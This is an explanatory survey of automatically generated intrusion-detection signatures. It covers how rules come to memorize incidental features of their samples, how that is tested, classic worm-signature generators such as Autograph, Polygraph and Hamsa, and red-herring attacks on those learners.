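# Machine-generated detection signatures: when they generalize and when they memorize surface features

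## What a detection signature is and how to tell whether it has memorized its samples

A detection signature, also called a rule, is an explicit test that marks a piece of network traffic, a file, a log entry or an email as malicious. It usually consists of required strings or field values joined by simple logic, and a program applies it to every item it inspects. According to *GenTI* (Hadi, Yasmin and Shoker, 2026), a benchmark for machine-generated rules, rule-based systems are the dominant choice in many organizations because machine-learning detectors are opaque and can raise many false alerts.

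Experts have traditionally written signatures by hand, after an attack has appeared. *Polygraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2005) put the usual delay at hours or days after the release of a new worm, a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine. The volume is now far too large to handle by hand. *RULEAUTOPILOT* (Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu, 2026) cites a count by the testing institute AV-TEST of more than 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day. Researchers have therefore tried for over twenty years to have machines write signatures from samples, which are individual observed instances of an attack.

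A handful of samples resemble one another in many ways, and only some of those resemblances are related to the attack. A rule generalizes if it matches instances of the attack that weren't used to write it and doesn't match harmless activity. A rule that depends on accidental resemblances has memorized its samples, and it misses new instances that lack them.

### Where signatures run

An intrusion detection system inspects traffic on a single machine or at the gateway between an organization's network and the internet. When a signature matches, the system may raise an alarm or block the traffic. Snort and Suricata are the two standard open-source engines, and their rules have much the same structure. Suricata's *Rules Format* divides a rule into an action (what to do on a match), a header (protocol, addresses, ports and direction) and a set of options, which hold the detection logic. Its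 example rule raises an alert when a machine on the home network sends a web request that uses the GET method and has the word "rule" in its address. If the action is "drop" instead of "alert", the engine also discards the packet, so a mistaken match blocks legitimate traffic.

The "content" option matters most for memorizing, because it matches a given string and the machine has to decide which string to use. In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) questioned three professionals with rule-writing experience, who consistently named "content" as the most critical option.

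Other kinds of data have their own rule languages. YARA is for files. A YARA rule lists text or binary patterns and a Boolean condition over them, as VirusTotal's *Getting started* shows for YARA-X, the rewritten version meant to replace the original. Sigma is for logs, and its public repository, SigmaHQ, holds more than 3,000 rules that users can convert into the query languages of different log-analysis products. Sublime Security's Message Query Language (MQL) is for email, and its detection rules run on live mail, according to the company's *MQL Rules*.

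### What an attack needs and what its samples share

Suppose an attack message works only if it contains two tokens (strings of bytes), K and R. Three samples of the attack also share the header "Monday", because a sensor captured them all on a Monday. A generator that keeps whatever the samples have in common will produce the rule "K and R and Monday". This rule matches all three samples but misses the same attack on Tuesday, when the header is different.

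K and R are invariant content, meaning that every working instance must contain them because the attack fails without them. "Monday" is an incidental feature, which the samples share but the attack does not need. Cutting the rule down too far, for example to K alone, can make it match harmless messages, since they may well contain K.

| Rule | Monday's three samples | The same attack on Tuesday | A harmless message containing K |
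|---|---|---|---|
| K and R and Monday | matches | misses | ignores |
| K and R | matches | matches | ignores |
| K | matches | matches | flags by mistake |

All three rules have the same result in the column for Monday's samples, the only column available to a generator that has only those samples.

More samples help if the resemblances are accidental. If each message has 100 incidental features, and each feature takes one of seven values at random, two samples will agree on about 14 features (100/7) and three samples on about 2 (100/49). Five samples have only about a 4% chance of agreeing on any. Newsome and colleagues built samples of worms whose variable bytes were random, then used their signature generator, Polygraph, to produce signatures from between 2 and 100 of them. Signatures from two samples included strings the pair shared only by coincidence, and these signatures missed 100%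 of new instances. With three or more samples, every trial produced the correct signature.

That result depends on the samples being independent, which the random filling guaranteed. Real samples often come from one sensor, one week or one campaign. A hundred messages caught on the same Monday all share "Monday", just as three would, and collecting more messages on Mondays won't remove it from the rule.

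### Why the distinction is a causal one

For Newsome and colleagues, invariant bytes are those that, if changed, make the exploit stop working (an exploit is the input that takes advantage of a software flaw). Bytes that may take any value without affecting the attack they call wildcard bytes. This is a causal definition in a plain sense: a feature is causal if removing it would stop the attack. It refers to an experiment on the attack, and counting over samples is no substitute. In the toy example K, R and "Monday" each occur in three samples out of three. Comparison with harmless traffic need not separate them either. If the harmless messages all date from other days of the week, "Monday" distinguishes the two sets perfectly. (A neural network trained on such data can come to rely on the same kind of feature, which researchers then call a shortcut.)

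The evidence must therefore come from deliberate variation or from knowledge of the program under attack. The Polygraph team used such knowledge to establish that invariant content exists. They read server source code where they could get it, studied how existing exploits worked, and surveyed more than fifteen known vulnerabilities. Nearly all required some fixed content in any successful exploit, though the team stressed that not every vulnerability has this property. The fixed content was mainly protocol keywords or constants that lead the server into the flawed part of its code, and values that an exploit writes over an address in memory. The SQLSlammer worm, for instance, had to begin with one particular byte to reach the flaw. A vulnerability-based signature goes further and describes all the inputs that trigger a flaw, whatever attack delivers them.

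Before applying the removal test, somebody must decide what counts as the same attack, and this choice matters a good deal for recent systems. Malware commonly reports to a server run by its operator. Rehman and colleagues print a rule from Emerging Threats Open, a free public ruleset, that matches any attempt to look up one such server's domain name. The domain is necessary for a copy of the malware that has only that name built in, since the copy cannot reach its operator without it. It is still incidental to the malware family, because the operator can register another name and issue a new copy.

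Domains, network addresses and file hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file's exact contents) are the usual indicators of compromise, specific traces that an attacker can change easily. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (Bertiger, Filar and colleagues, 2025) treats a direct match on any of them as a sign that a rule is brittle. That seems right as a general presumption, but such rules are still useful, and experts write them too. Defenders can deploy them quickly against servers that attackers are using now, though the rules catch less as attackers move to new ones.

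### Counting the errors

A false positive is harmless activity that the signature flags. A false negative is an attack that it misses. Two ratios summarize them, where TP, FP and FN stand for the numbers of correctly flagged attacks, false positives and false negatives:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of alerts that are real, and recall is the share of attacks that raise an alert. Suppose the toy attack arrives ten times a day for a week. The rule "K and R and Monday" flags 10 messages, all of them attacks, and misses the other 60 attacks, so its precision is 100% and its recall is about 14%. Precision alone therefore cannot show that a rule is memorized, and choosing rules by precision tends to favour memorized ones. Adding a required string never makes a rule match anything new, so it cannot create a false positive. A human or machine author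 trying to avoid false alarms can therefore keep adding details from the sample.

The pressure is severe because harmless activity far outnumbers attacks. Axelsson (1999) illustrates this in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* with a site of a few tens of workstations that produces 1,000,000 log records a day. The site suffers two intrusions a day, each touching ten records, so 20 records are malicious and 999,980 are harmless. A detector with perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 flags the 20 malicious records and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its alarms (20/1,020) are real. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, it flags about 10 harmless records, and two thirds of its alarms (20/30) are real. Recall matters much less than the false-positive rate: at the lower rate, a detector that catches only 70%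 of the malicious records still has 58% of its alarms correct. Axelsson expected a security officer faced with mostly false alarms to learn to ignore them all.

The problem is worse for network traffic than for log files. Hadi and colleagues note that Snort and Suricata can process several million packets a second. At three million, a rule that wrongly matched one packet in a million would raise three false alerts every second, or about 259,000 a day. The meaning of a false-positive rate therefore depends on what a paper counts. Axelsson's percentage is not comparable with that of Rehman and colleagues, because Axelsson counts log records, while they measure the share of harmless captures (recordings of network traffic) that set off at least one alert.

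Measuring recall raises a different problem, because it requires counting the attacks that nobody flagged. Bertiger and colleagues at Sublime Security observe that practitioners very rarely count false negatives, since "we do not know what we do not know", so the team grades rules mainly by precision.

There are ways around this, but each has a drawback. The Polygraph team made their own worm samples, so they could measure recall exactly, but only for worms they had built. Rehman and colleagues run the public, expert-written Emerging Threats Open rules over each capture and treat whatever those rules flag as the truth. Recall then means the share of the expert rules' detections that the machine-generated rules reproduce. An attack that both sets of rules miss is left out of the calculation, and a valid sign of the malware that only the machine-generated rules detect is counted as an error.

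### Two meanings of memorizing, and a test for each

Running a new rule on the sample that produced it can show that the rule is broken, perhaps because it expects traffic in the wrong direction, but a match shows very little. A rule consisting of a file's hash always matches that file and stays silent on every harmless file, but it misses any copy of the malware with a single byte changed. The rule "K and R and Monday" also matches its source and stays silent on harmless files. Rehman and colleagues require each rule to fire on its source capture, but they treat this as a minimum and add that a rule which does so "may be memorizing it".

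A held-out variant, an instance of the same attack kept back from the rule writer and used only for testing, can show whether a rule has memorized its samples. The choice of variant matters more than the number. If an experimenter randomly splits the messages caught on Monday, writes the rule from one half and tests it on the other, a rule that memorized the word "Monday" gets a perfect score because the word is in both halves. The held-out message must differ in the features suspected of being incidental, so in this case it has to come from Tuesday. Rehman and colleagues replay the rules from each malware capture against every other capture, and score captures of the same malware family separately from those of other families. The separate scores keep a rule that fires on everything from passing as a success, since it would also do well on its own family.

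The large language models behind most recent rule writers can memorize in another sense. Their training data may include public rulesets, threat reports and well-known research captures, so a model given a sample of familiar malware may reproduce a published rule or indicator instead of deriving one from the traffic. Di Filippo and colleagues cite this as one reason for not using captures from common benchmark datasets. They supply their model with vulnerability descriptions and exploit code, so that it must reason its way to a rule. This only partly addresses the problem, because descriptions and exploit code are often public too.

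The more direct test uses attacks newer than the model's training data. One of the models that Rehman and colleagues use has a training cutoff of June 2024, and they report separately on malware that appeared later. The date when the relevant indicators were first published also matters, because a recent capture can contain an old malware family whose rules and domains were public long before the cutoff.

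Bertiger and colleagues remove one human-written rule at a time from the reference library that their system consults, then have the system write a rule for an email that the missing rule would have caught. The system can't copy the missing rule from the library, and the researchers can compare its rule with the human-written one. However, the underlying language model may still have seen the missing rule in its training data.

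A rule can pass either test and fail the other. If a model recalls a good expert rule, that rule may match held-out variants very well, but the score doesn't measure how the model would handle an attack no one has described yet. A model can't recall a published signature for malware first seen last week, but it may still write a rule that contains only the domain in its one sample.

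## Worm signatures built from repeated byte strings: Autograph and Polygraph

The worm-signature generators of 2003 and 2004 had no published rules to draw on, so they worked only from captured traffic, and they had to work quickly. *Automated Worm Fingerprinting* (Singh, Estan and colleagues, 2004) reports that the CodeRed worm took over fourteen hours to infect the machines vulnerable to it in 2001, while Slammer, some 18 months later, took less than ten minutes. The paper cites simulations in which containing a worm as fast as Slammer requires a signature within five minutes, and perhaps within one. A generator that must work that fast has only the few samples that arrive early in an outbreak.

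### Three generators that looked for one string

Kreibich and Crowcroft described the simplest method in *Honeycomb* (2003). They attached a program to a honeypot, a decoy machine that legitimate users have no reason to contact, so all traffic to it is suspect. The program compares each incoming message with earlier messages to the same port (the number that identifies a service on a machine, such as web or mail). It extracts the longest string of bytes that two messages share and adds it to a signature if the string exceeds a minimum length.

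In 24 hours on a home cable connection, the program produced 25 signatures with content strings, which averaged 136 bytes. The longest described the Slammer worm, after six hits, and the CodeRed II worm, after three. Kreibich and Crowcroft called these two signatures "extremely precise" but reported no error rates. In a footnote, they limited the claim to worms that "are not polymorphic", meaning that their bytes stay the same from copy to copy. They also warned that long sequences belonging to an ordinary protocol could cause false positives.

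Singh and colleagues ran EarlyBird, which needs no honeypot, on part of a university network for eight months. It counts how often strings recur in all passing traffic and, for the frequent ones, how many different machines send and receive them. In live use, a string became a signature only after it had recurred at least three times or so and traveled from about 30 sources to about 30 destinations. EarlyBird counts machines because harmless programs also send repeated strings. A mail program, for example, sends the same user name to the same server all day.

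Lowering the requirement to two sources and two destinations let EarlyBird detect Slammer within one second instead of up to five, but it also produced about a hundred times as many signatures, most of them probably false. Even at the stricter setting, standard mail and web headers, spam, and popular files on the BitTorrent file-sharing network passed both tests. Singh and colleagues handled most of these cases with a list of exceptions. EarlyBird did detect every worm outbreak that public security mailing lists reported during the period.

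### How Autograph builds a signature

*Autograph* (Kim and Karp, 2004) runs at the edge of a network, where it monitors all incoming traffic. A worm that chooses addresses at random will often try machines that do not exist, so Autograph first filters traffic by recording failed connection attempts. Once an outside address has failed to reach more than a set number of internal addresses, Autograph treats it as a scanner and puts every later successful connection from it into a suspicious pool. Each connection in the pool is represented as a flow, the whole sequence of bytes sent over it. Kim and Karp deliberately chose a simple and inaccurate filter to show that the later steps could tolerate some harmless flows in the pool.

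Autograph next cuts each flow's payload (its content) into blocks at points determined by the bytes themselves. If the blocks had a fixed length, one extra byte near the start of a copy would shift every block after it. To find the cuts, Autograph slides a window of a few bytes along the payload, four in the main experiments, and at each position computes a fingerprint, a number derived from the bytes in the window. If dividing the fingerprint by a chosen number *a* leaves a preset remainder, the block ends there. On random content this happens with probability 1/*a* at each position, so the blocks average about *a* bytes. An inserted byte changes the block around it, but the cuts elsewhere stay in the same places in the content. Autograph also sets minimum and maximum lengths to prevent tiny blocks and blocks as long as the whole payload.

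In the last step, Autograph counts how many suspicious flows contain each block. It discards blocks that came from only one source, because Kim and Karp had found that misconfigured machines typically produced these. Of the rest, the block that appears in the most flows becomes the first signature. Autograph then removes the flows that match it and repeats the count on the remaining flows to choose the next signature, until the signatures cover a chosen fraction *w* of the pool. An administrator can also supply a list of common harmless strings that may not become signatures, but the procedure does not otherwise compare blocks with harmless traffic.

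Kim and Karp ran Autograph on 24 hours of web traffic from ICSI, a research institute in Berkeley. Of about 102,000 incoming flows, 1,396 came from worms. In one run, the first signature matched CodeRed II, which accounted for 28% of the suspicious flows. The next 16 matched the Nimda worm, one for each different request that an infected machine sent. About 5% of the suspicious flows were harmless. When *w* was set high enough to cover these too, Autograph began to generate signatures from them, most often from standard text at the end of a web message. With *w* between 90% and 94.8%, the signatures produced no false positives or false negatives.

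Kim and Karp measured this perfect score on the training data, the same 24 hours of traffic that had produced the signatures. They offered it as very preliminary evidence that a good setting can exist, and did not expect the same range to work at other sites or times. Their reference labels were also imperfect, because they counted as worms the flows flagged by the stock signatures of Bro, an intrusion detection system. Some of Autograph's apparent false positives turned out to be Nimda infections that Bro had missed, so Kim and Karp corrected the count.

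Block length involves a trade-off between false positives and false negatives. Average block lengths of 64 or 128 bytes avoided most false positives, but Autograph then needed a separate signature for each variant of a worm. With averages as short as 16 bytes, it could cover several Nimda requests with one signature based on text they shared, at a greater risk of matching harmless traffic.

Autograph also trades speed against accuracy. Kim and Karp simulated an outbreak among 338,652 vulnerable machines, with 63 Autograph monitors that shared the addresses of scanning hosts. At one setting, the system produced a signature before the worm had infected 2% of the machines, and none of its signatures caused false positives. A more sensitive filter produced a signature earlier, when worm traffic stood out less from the background and a mistaken signature was more likely.

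### The assumption of one fixed string

Newsome and colleagues, who built Polygraph the following year, pointed out that Honeycomb, EarlyBird and Autograph all rely on the assumption that a single string appears in every copy of the worm and is long enough not to appear in harmless traffic to the same port.

This assumption was safe for the worms of the time. Singh and colleagues observed that every worm then in circulation had at least 400 bytes of fixed content. Most worms spread as exact copies of themselves, and copies of the ones that varied still shared long stretches of bytes.

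However, an attack doesn't need most of those bytes. The same program can be encoded in many ways, and the worm's body stayed fixed only because its author had not varied it. Honeycomb's signature for CodeRed II, for example, left out the long web request through which the worm reaches the flaw. It used the bytes of the worm's body that follow the request, because they formed a longer string. A signature like this has memorized its samples, and it still works as long as every new instance is a copy of the old ones.

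Kim and Karp also tested Autograph on a harder worm, a version of CodeRed II in which they replaced the filler and the program with random bytes and left only the web request command and a 56-byte sequence fixed. Autograph could still find a short signature if they set the block size small enough. But if a worm's fixed content shrinks to a few bytes in several places, no block length works, because long blocks include bytes that vary and short blocks match harmless traffic.

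### What stays fixed when a worm varies everything it can

Newsome and colleagues designed Polygraph for this case. They distinguished code bytes from invariant and wildcard bytes. Code bytes make up the worm's own program. A polymorphic worm typically encrypts them under a different key in each copy and puts a small decryption routine in front, which also changes form.

The tools that rewrote programs in this way in 2005 were imperfect. The team used one of them, Clet, to generate 100 versions of the same program and found strings common to all 100 decryption routines. They decided not to rely on this weakness because a better tool could remove it. In their tests, they filled the code bytes at random so that any success would have to come from the invariant bytes.

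In the flaws surveyed in the Polygraph paper, the fixed bytes an exploit needs came in short, scattered pieces. The Apache-Knacker exploit, which attacks a web server, needs the standard words of a web request, a "Host:" header that occurs twice, and part of an address that it writes into the server's memory. The Lion worm attacks servers that look up domain names, and its useful fixed content is one piece of two bytes and another of three. AdmWorm, which attacks the same kind of server, needs only an address and no fixed protocol words.

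None of these pieces is safe to use alone as a signature, because the protocol words occur in harmless requests and the team also found the address bytes in ordinary web traffic. Polygraph therefore requires several pieces together.

### Polygraph's three kinds of signature

Polygraph starts with two pools of traffic that another program has labelled, a suspicious pool of attacks and an innocuous pool of harmless traffic. From the suspicious pool it extracts tokens, which are strings of at least two bytes that occur in at least three of the samples. A string inside a longer token, such as "TTP" in "HTTP", becomes a token only if it also appears often enough elsewhere. Polygraph then discards the rest of the payload and treats each flow as a series of tokens.

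A conjunction signature is the set of tokens that appear in every sample, whether or not the attack needs them. A new flow matches if it contains all of these tokens, in any order.

A token-subsequence signature also fixes the order of its tokens. To build one, Polygraph aligns two samples, keeps what matches, aligns the result with a third sample, and so on through the pool. The alignment has to favour unbroken strings because scattered bytes are more likely to match by chance. In the paper's example, the longest series of letters that "oxnxexzxtwox" and "ytwoyoynyeyz" share in order is o, n, e, z, with gaps between, but they also share the unbroken string "two". A random text of 1,000 bytes has a 54.8% chance of containing the four scattered letters in order, but only about a 1 in 17,000 chance of containing "two" (998 positions, and 256³ possible strings of three bytes). Polygraph therefore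 gives one point for each matching byte and subtracts 0.8 for each gap between matches. The scattered letters score 4 − 3 × 0.8 = 1.6, and "two" scores 3.

A Bayes signature replaces the strict requirement with a sum of evidence. For each token *i*, Polygraph estimates *t*ᵢ, the share of suspicious flows that contain it, and *s*ᵢ, the probability that a harmless flow does. A token's score is essentially the logarithm of the ratio between them:

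score of a flow = sum of log(*t*ᵢ / *s*ᵢ) over the tokens it contains

A flow matches if its score exceeds a threshold. Polygraph chooses the threshold that misses the fewest suspicious flows while keeping false positives in the innocuous pool below a set limit. The formula treats tokens as independent, which is only roughly true. The advantage of scoring is that a worm can lack one of the tokens and still match.

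In practice the suspicious pool will contain some harmless flows, or two worms at once. A strict conjunction over such a pool would keep only what the worm shares with the harmless flows, which is of little use. Polygraph therefore clusters the flows. Each flow starts as its own cluster, with a signature that matches only that flow. For each possible merger of two clusters, Polygraph computes the resulting signature and tests it on the innocuous pool. It then carries out the merger with the fewest false positives. It repeats this until any further merger would cause too many false positives, then issues a signature for each cluster of at least three flows.

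### The Apache-Knacker test

To test the signatures, the team made polymorphic versions of three real exploits. The harmless web traffic came from a research laboratory in Pittsburgh. The team used five days of it, containing 45,111 flows, as the innocuous pool. They tested on a ten-day recording of 125,301 flows that began ten days after the first one ended. For the exploit aimed at the flaw that the Lion worm uses, they instead took traffic from a busy name server, with a million flows for testing.

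| Signature | Apache-Knacker: false-positive rate | Flows wrongly flagged, of 125,301 | Lion's flaw: false-positive rate | Flows wrongly flagged, of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest shared string | 92.5% | about 115,900 | 0.3279% | about 3,280 |
| Best single string | 0.008% | about 10 | 0.0023% | about 23 |
| Conjunction | 0.0024% | about 3 | 0% | 0 |
| Ordered tokens | 0.0008% | about 1 | 0% | 0 |
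| Bayes | 0.008% | about 10 | 0.0023% | about 23 |

All of these signatures matched every new instance of the worm. The longest shared string for Apache-Knacker was "HTTP/1.1" with a line break, which nearly every web request contains. The best single string was two bytes of the address. The team found it by trying every candidate and choosing the one with the fewest false positives, not by using a signature generator, so the comparison favours single strings. In practice, the Bayes signature was equivalent to this two-byte string, because the two bytes scored 3.15, above the threshold of 1.99, and the other tokens together scored about 0.12.

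Requiring several tokens clearly helps, but the results for the conjunction and the ordered tokens differ by only two flows at one small site. The evidence on false positives is sound in one important respect, because the harmless test traffic was recorded later than the training traffic.

The evidence on missed attacks is weaker. The test instances came from the same program as the training samples, and that program added random headers that the exploit does not need. The ordered signature requires a colon and a space before each "Host:" header, exactly where those random headers stood. Polygraph seems to have included a trace of that program in what the team called the correct signature. Every test instance also contained such headers, so this problem could not show up in the 0% miss rate.

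Polygraph also tolerated a good deal of noise. With five worm flows and up to 50 harmless ones in the suspicious pool, clustering still isolated the worm and produced the same signature as before. At the highest noise levels, it also produced some signatures from clusters of harmless flows, which caused false positives. The Bayes method worked without clustering until noise exceeded 80% of the pool, then missed every worm because it was set to ignore any token found in less than 20% of the pool.

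### Why two samples fail and more succeed

Adding a third sample turned Polygraph's signatures from useless to correct. A simple model shows how this can happen.

Suppose an attack has *k* incidental features, each of which occurs in any one instance with probability *p*, independently of the rest. A conjunction learned from *s* samples includes a feature only if all *s* samples have it, which has probability *p*^*s*. The feature then does harm if the new instance lacks it, which has probability 1 − *p*. Each feature therefore causes a miss with probability *p*^*s*(1 − *p*), and the signature matches only if none of the *k* features does so:

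probability of a miss = 1 − (1 − *p*^*s*(1 − *p*))^*k*

The table gives the result for 200 features.

| Samples | Chance of a miss if *p* = 0.1 | Chance of a miss if *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 16% | nearly 100% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 96% |
| 10 | nearly 0% | 9% |

A similar calculation applies to Polygraph's random bytes. Each Apache-Knacker sample had about 900 wildcard bytes, so two samples offer about 810,000 pairs of positions. Two random two-byte strings match once in 65,536 cases, so the samples will share about 12 such strings by coincidence. A new instance has only about a 1.4% chance of containing any given one of them, so a signature that requires all 12 would miss almost every new instance. With three samples, the expected number of shared strings falls to about 0.17. By this rough count, about one three-sample signature in six would still contain a stray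 string, and the team's five trials per setting could easily have produced none.

The second column of probabilities shows that common features are harder to remove than rare ones. For *s* samples, the most damaging feature occurs in a fraction *s*/(*s* + 1) of instances. With ten samples, that fraction is about 91%, so the feature can appear in all ten and still be absent from some later instances.

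Newsome and colleagues tested a less varied worm, in which each of about 900 wildcard bytes took one of only two values. The conjunction and ordered signatures needed more samples before they generalized. Bayes signatures still worked because they do not require every token to be present.

More samples solved the problem in that test because the samples were independent of one another. An attacker can break this independence by placing the same red herring (an incidental feature meant for the learner to pick up) in every early sample. Then *p*^*s* no longer describes how often all the samples share a feature.

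### Hamsa: adding tokens until the signature is specific enough

*Hamsa* (Li, Sanghi and colleagues, 2006) builds a signature by adding one token at a time, rather than starting with everything the samples share, as a conjunction does. Each signature is a set of tokens with a minimum count for each, such as two occurrences of "Host:".

At each step, Hamsa considers only tokens that would keep the signature's false-positive rate on normal traffic under a limit, which tightens as the signature grows. In the experiments, the limit was 15% of normal flows for the first token and halved with each token added. From the tokens that qualify, Hamsa picks the one that leaves the signature matching the largest number of suspicious flows. The basic version stops as soon as the false-positive rate is low enough. A more general version builds signatures of several lengths and chooses between them with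 a score that rewards coverage and penalizes false positives. Both versions can leave out tokens that aren't needed for specificity.

Li and colleagues proved a bound on how many worm flows this procedure can miss, assuming that the worm's invariant tokens are rare enough in normal traffic to meet the limits. If the limits for five tokens are 20%, 8%, 4%, 2% and 1%, and 10% of the suspicious pool is noise, the signature misses at most 3.89% of the worm flows in that pool, whatever the worm's author does with the other bytes.

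The guarantee applies to the worm flows in the training pool. It extends to new instances only if the pool is also a random sample of all the worm's copies, and Li and colleagues assumed that the attacker does not control the samples.

In tests on five sets of synthetic samples, Hamsa's signatures detected all 5,000 further instances of each. Hamsa also ran 64 to 361 times as fast as Polygraph.

However, Hamsa's final step partly undoes its selective choice of tokens. After choosing a signature, it finds every token shared by the suspicious flows that the signature matches and adds them all. This lowers the risk of false positives, and the signature still matches every flow in the pool that it matched before. But like a conjunction, it can miss new flows that lack one of the added tokens.

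Li and colleagues reported such a failure. Some polymorphic tools pad a worm with English words, and in one set of samples 95% of the instances happened to contain the letters "ER". A signature built from a small pool included "ER", and it matched every training sample but missed 5% of new ones. The problem arose in pools of 10 to 50 flows, a fifth of them noise. The chance that every worm flow contains "ER" is about 66% in a pool of 10, which has 8 worm flows, and about 13% in a pool of 50, which has 40. In a pool of 100, which has 80, the chance is under 2%, which fits their advice to use a pool of about that size for an unknown worm.

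### Flaws that require no distinctive bytes

Polygraph and Hamsa both depend on the attack containing something that harmless traffic seldom contains. Van Gundy, Chen and colleagues (2007), in *Feature Omission Vulnerabilities*, named this the feature addition assumption and argued that it can fail for flaws triggered when an input leaves out a part the format requires. An attack on such a flaw can consist of pieces that harmless inputs also contain, and differ from those inputs only in lacking the required part.

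Neither system can learn that an attack lacks a particular string, because both take their tokens only from strings that occur in the attack samples. Even if they could detect the absence, a conjunction could not express it, since it can only require strings to be present.

Van Gundy and colleagues found a real flaw of this kind in widely used image software and tested both systems on it, with pools of 5 to 200 samples. The median conjunction, ordered and Hamsa signatures raised no false alarms but missed every new instance. The best signature among these three types missed 82.7%, and the best Bayes signature missed 63.11%. Trying 300 combinations of settings for Hamsa did not improve on its best result.

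The signatures had failed in almost the same way as the toy rule that required the word "Monday". The web server that delivered the samples stamped each reply with the date and time. The harmless pool dated from before the simulated outbreak, so its timestamps differed from those in the attack samples. The signatures therefore included the attack timestamps, and were useful for only one minute for one version of the exploit and ten minutes for the other. In a few cases, Hamsa's final step made this worse by expanding a signature that contained very little of the timestamp into one that contained as much of it as possible.

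Removing the timestamps would not have fixed the signatures, because too little else in them was distinctive. How useful a token is depends on the surrounding traffic as well as on the attack. The two address bytes that had identified Apache-Knacker with about ten false alarms in 125,301 web flows also appeared in one version of this exploit. In this traffic, they occurred in about 63% of the harmless flows, because compressed images contain nearly every short string somewhere.

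The importance of this objection depends on how common such flaws are, which neither team measured. The Polygraph survey was small, and Van Gundy and colleagues demonstrated only one exception in detail. But their account of the timestamps applies more widely. Polygraph and Hamsa could judge tokens only by their frequency in the two pools, and by that measure the timestamp was a better choice than anything the flaw required. A human analyst who knows the web protocol would see that the date has nothing to do with the exploit.

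## Misleading training samples: the 2006 attacks on Polygraph and the limits proved in 2008

The timestamp that spoiled the signatures in the test by Van Gundy and colleagues got into the samples by accident. A worm's author can insert a similar feature on purpose, since the author controls almost everything in the samples that a signature generator learns from. Newsome, Karp and Song studied this problem in *Paragraph* in 2006, using Polygraph, which they had published a year earlier, as their main test case. They observed that most learning methods assume training data from an indifferent source, such as nature, or from a helpful teacher, whereas a worm-signature generator learns from a malicious one.

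Li and colleagues listed four assumptions behind Hamsa. They assumed that an attacker cannot control which worm samples the system encounters, control which of those samples enter the suspicious pool, change how often tokens occur in normal traffic, or choose which harmless flows enter the suspicious pool by mistake. Van Gundy and colleagues pointed out that Polygraph also depends on the last two. None of the four restricts what a worm's author puts inside a sample, and controlling those contents was enough to mislead Polygraph's conjunction learner.

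### Red herrings in correctly labelled samples

Polygraph's conjunction signature keeps every token that all the samples share, so it will contain the content the exploit needs plus every shared red herring, or planted incidental feature. The rule "K and R and Monday" has the same flaw, except that here an attacker chose the incidental feature. Nothing in either training pool reveals the problem.

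All the labels are correct, because each sample is a working copy of the worm. The mistake is assuming that later copies will share every feature the early copies had in common.

More samples still help, but far more slowly than when the Polygraph team filled the variable bytes at random and coincidences rarely survived a third sample. A red herring survives until the learner receives a copy without it, and the worm's author decides when that happens. A copy that the signature misses shows only that the tokens absent from that copy are unnecessary. The updated signature still requires all the others, so it can fail again for the same reason. Newsome and colleagues assumed, in the learner's favor, that it keeps every sample and rebuilds the signature from the whole pool each time. They noted that otherwise the learner might never reach a correct signature.

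They also analysed red herrings that appear in only some copies. To check their formula, they generated copies of a real web-server exploit, ran Polygraph's conjunction learner on them and tested each signature on 1,000 further copies. The measured miss rates agreed with the formula.

Polygraph's clustering, which protects it against ordinary noise, does not remove red herrings. Let W stand for the content the exploit needs. Suppose that the samples in one cluster share the red herrings s₁, s₂ and s₃, and those in another share s₂, s₃ and s₄. If Polygraph merges the clusters, the signature is

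W and s₂ and s₃

If it keeps them apart, it issues two signatures, and a flow that matches either one must satisfy

W and s₂ and s₃ and (s₁ or s₄)

The second condition is stricter than the first, so separate clusters can only miss more copies.

### What the delay costs

Newsome and colleagues modelled a worm outbreak among one million vulnerable machines on an internet of about 4.3 billion addresses. The learner monitored 1,000 of those addresses, and the worm chose its targets at random. The model also favoured the defenders by assuming that the learner recognized every copy that reached a monitored address, and that it updated the signature and delivered it to everyone instantly.

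Under these conditions the worm's speed makes no difference, because a faster worm also delivers samples to the learner faster. For each copy that reaches a monitored address, the worm tries about 4.3 million addresses in all. Each vulnerable machine that is still uninfected has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being among them. If no signature works until the learner has seen *s* samples, the share of vulnerable machines infected by then is

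1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^*s*

An ordinary polymorphic worm had infected 4,990 machines by the time the learner had the five samples it needed. The paper gives this share as .0499%, but 4,990 in a million is 0.499%. With red herrings, the worm infected 305,000 to 330,000 machines, depending on how these changed from copy to copy. Newsome and colleagues concluded that the conjunction learner was unsuitable for a distributed defence against worms.

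By the same formula, monitoring 10,000 addresses instead of 1,000 would reduce the infections per sample to a tenth, and the 330,000 would fall to about 39,000. Real defenders would do worse than either figure suggests, because a signature takes time to distribute and a learner that has to correct itself repeatedly faces that delay with every correction.

### Why Hamsa and the Bayes signature resisted red herrings

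The damage depended heavily on how the learner chose its tokens. In one setting, Polygraph's conjunction signature missed about 70% of new copies after 100 samples, while Hamsa's missed only 5%. Hamsa stops adding tokens once the signature causes few enough false positives, so most of the red herrings never enter it. Hamsa was also harder to mislead predictably, because an attacker may not know which of several tokens it will pick when they are equally common in the samples. Newsome and colleagues found that this protection weakens if the attacker can also put noise into the suspicious pool.

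They attributed Hamsa's result to its stopping rule and did not discuss its final step, which adds back tokens that the matching flows share. A version that restores every shared token would presumably lose much of its advantage, so the 5% figure may make the complete system look better than it is.

Polygraph's Bayes signature resisted red herrings for a different reason. Polygraph sets the signature's threshold using harmless traffic. Suppose that the tokens an exploit needs score 4 in total, and that three red herrings add 2 each, so that every sample in the suspicious pool scores 10. If Polygraph sets the threshold at 3 based on the harmless traffic, the red herrings have no effect on it, because they do not occur in that traffic. A copy with no red herrings still scores 4 and matches. If the threshold were instead 10, the highest value that still matches all the samples, a copy with one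 fewer red herring would score 8 and escape. Newsome and colleagues explained that they chose the threshold this way to protect against attackers changing the red herrings.

The protection fails if the misleading tokens also occur in harmless messages. The Bayes method treats tokens as independent, but in real messages they often aren't. Suppose two phrases always occur together, in one harmless message out of ten. The method estimates that both occur in one out of a hundred, so it treats the pair as ten times rarer in harmless traffic than it is. The error grows quickly with more such phrases. If the worm samples contain some of these phrases, a harmless message that contains all of them can score higher than the worm.

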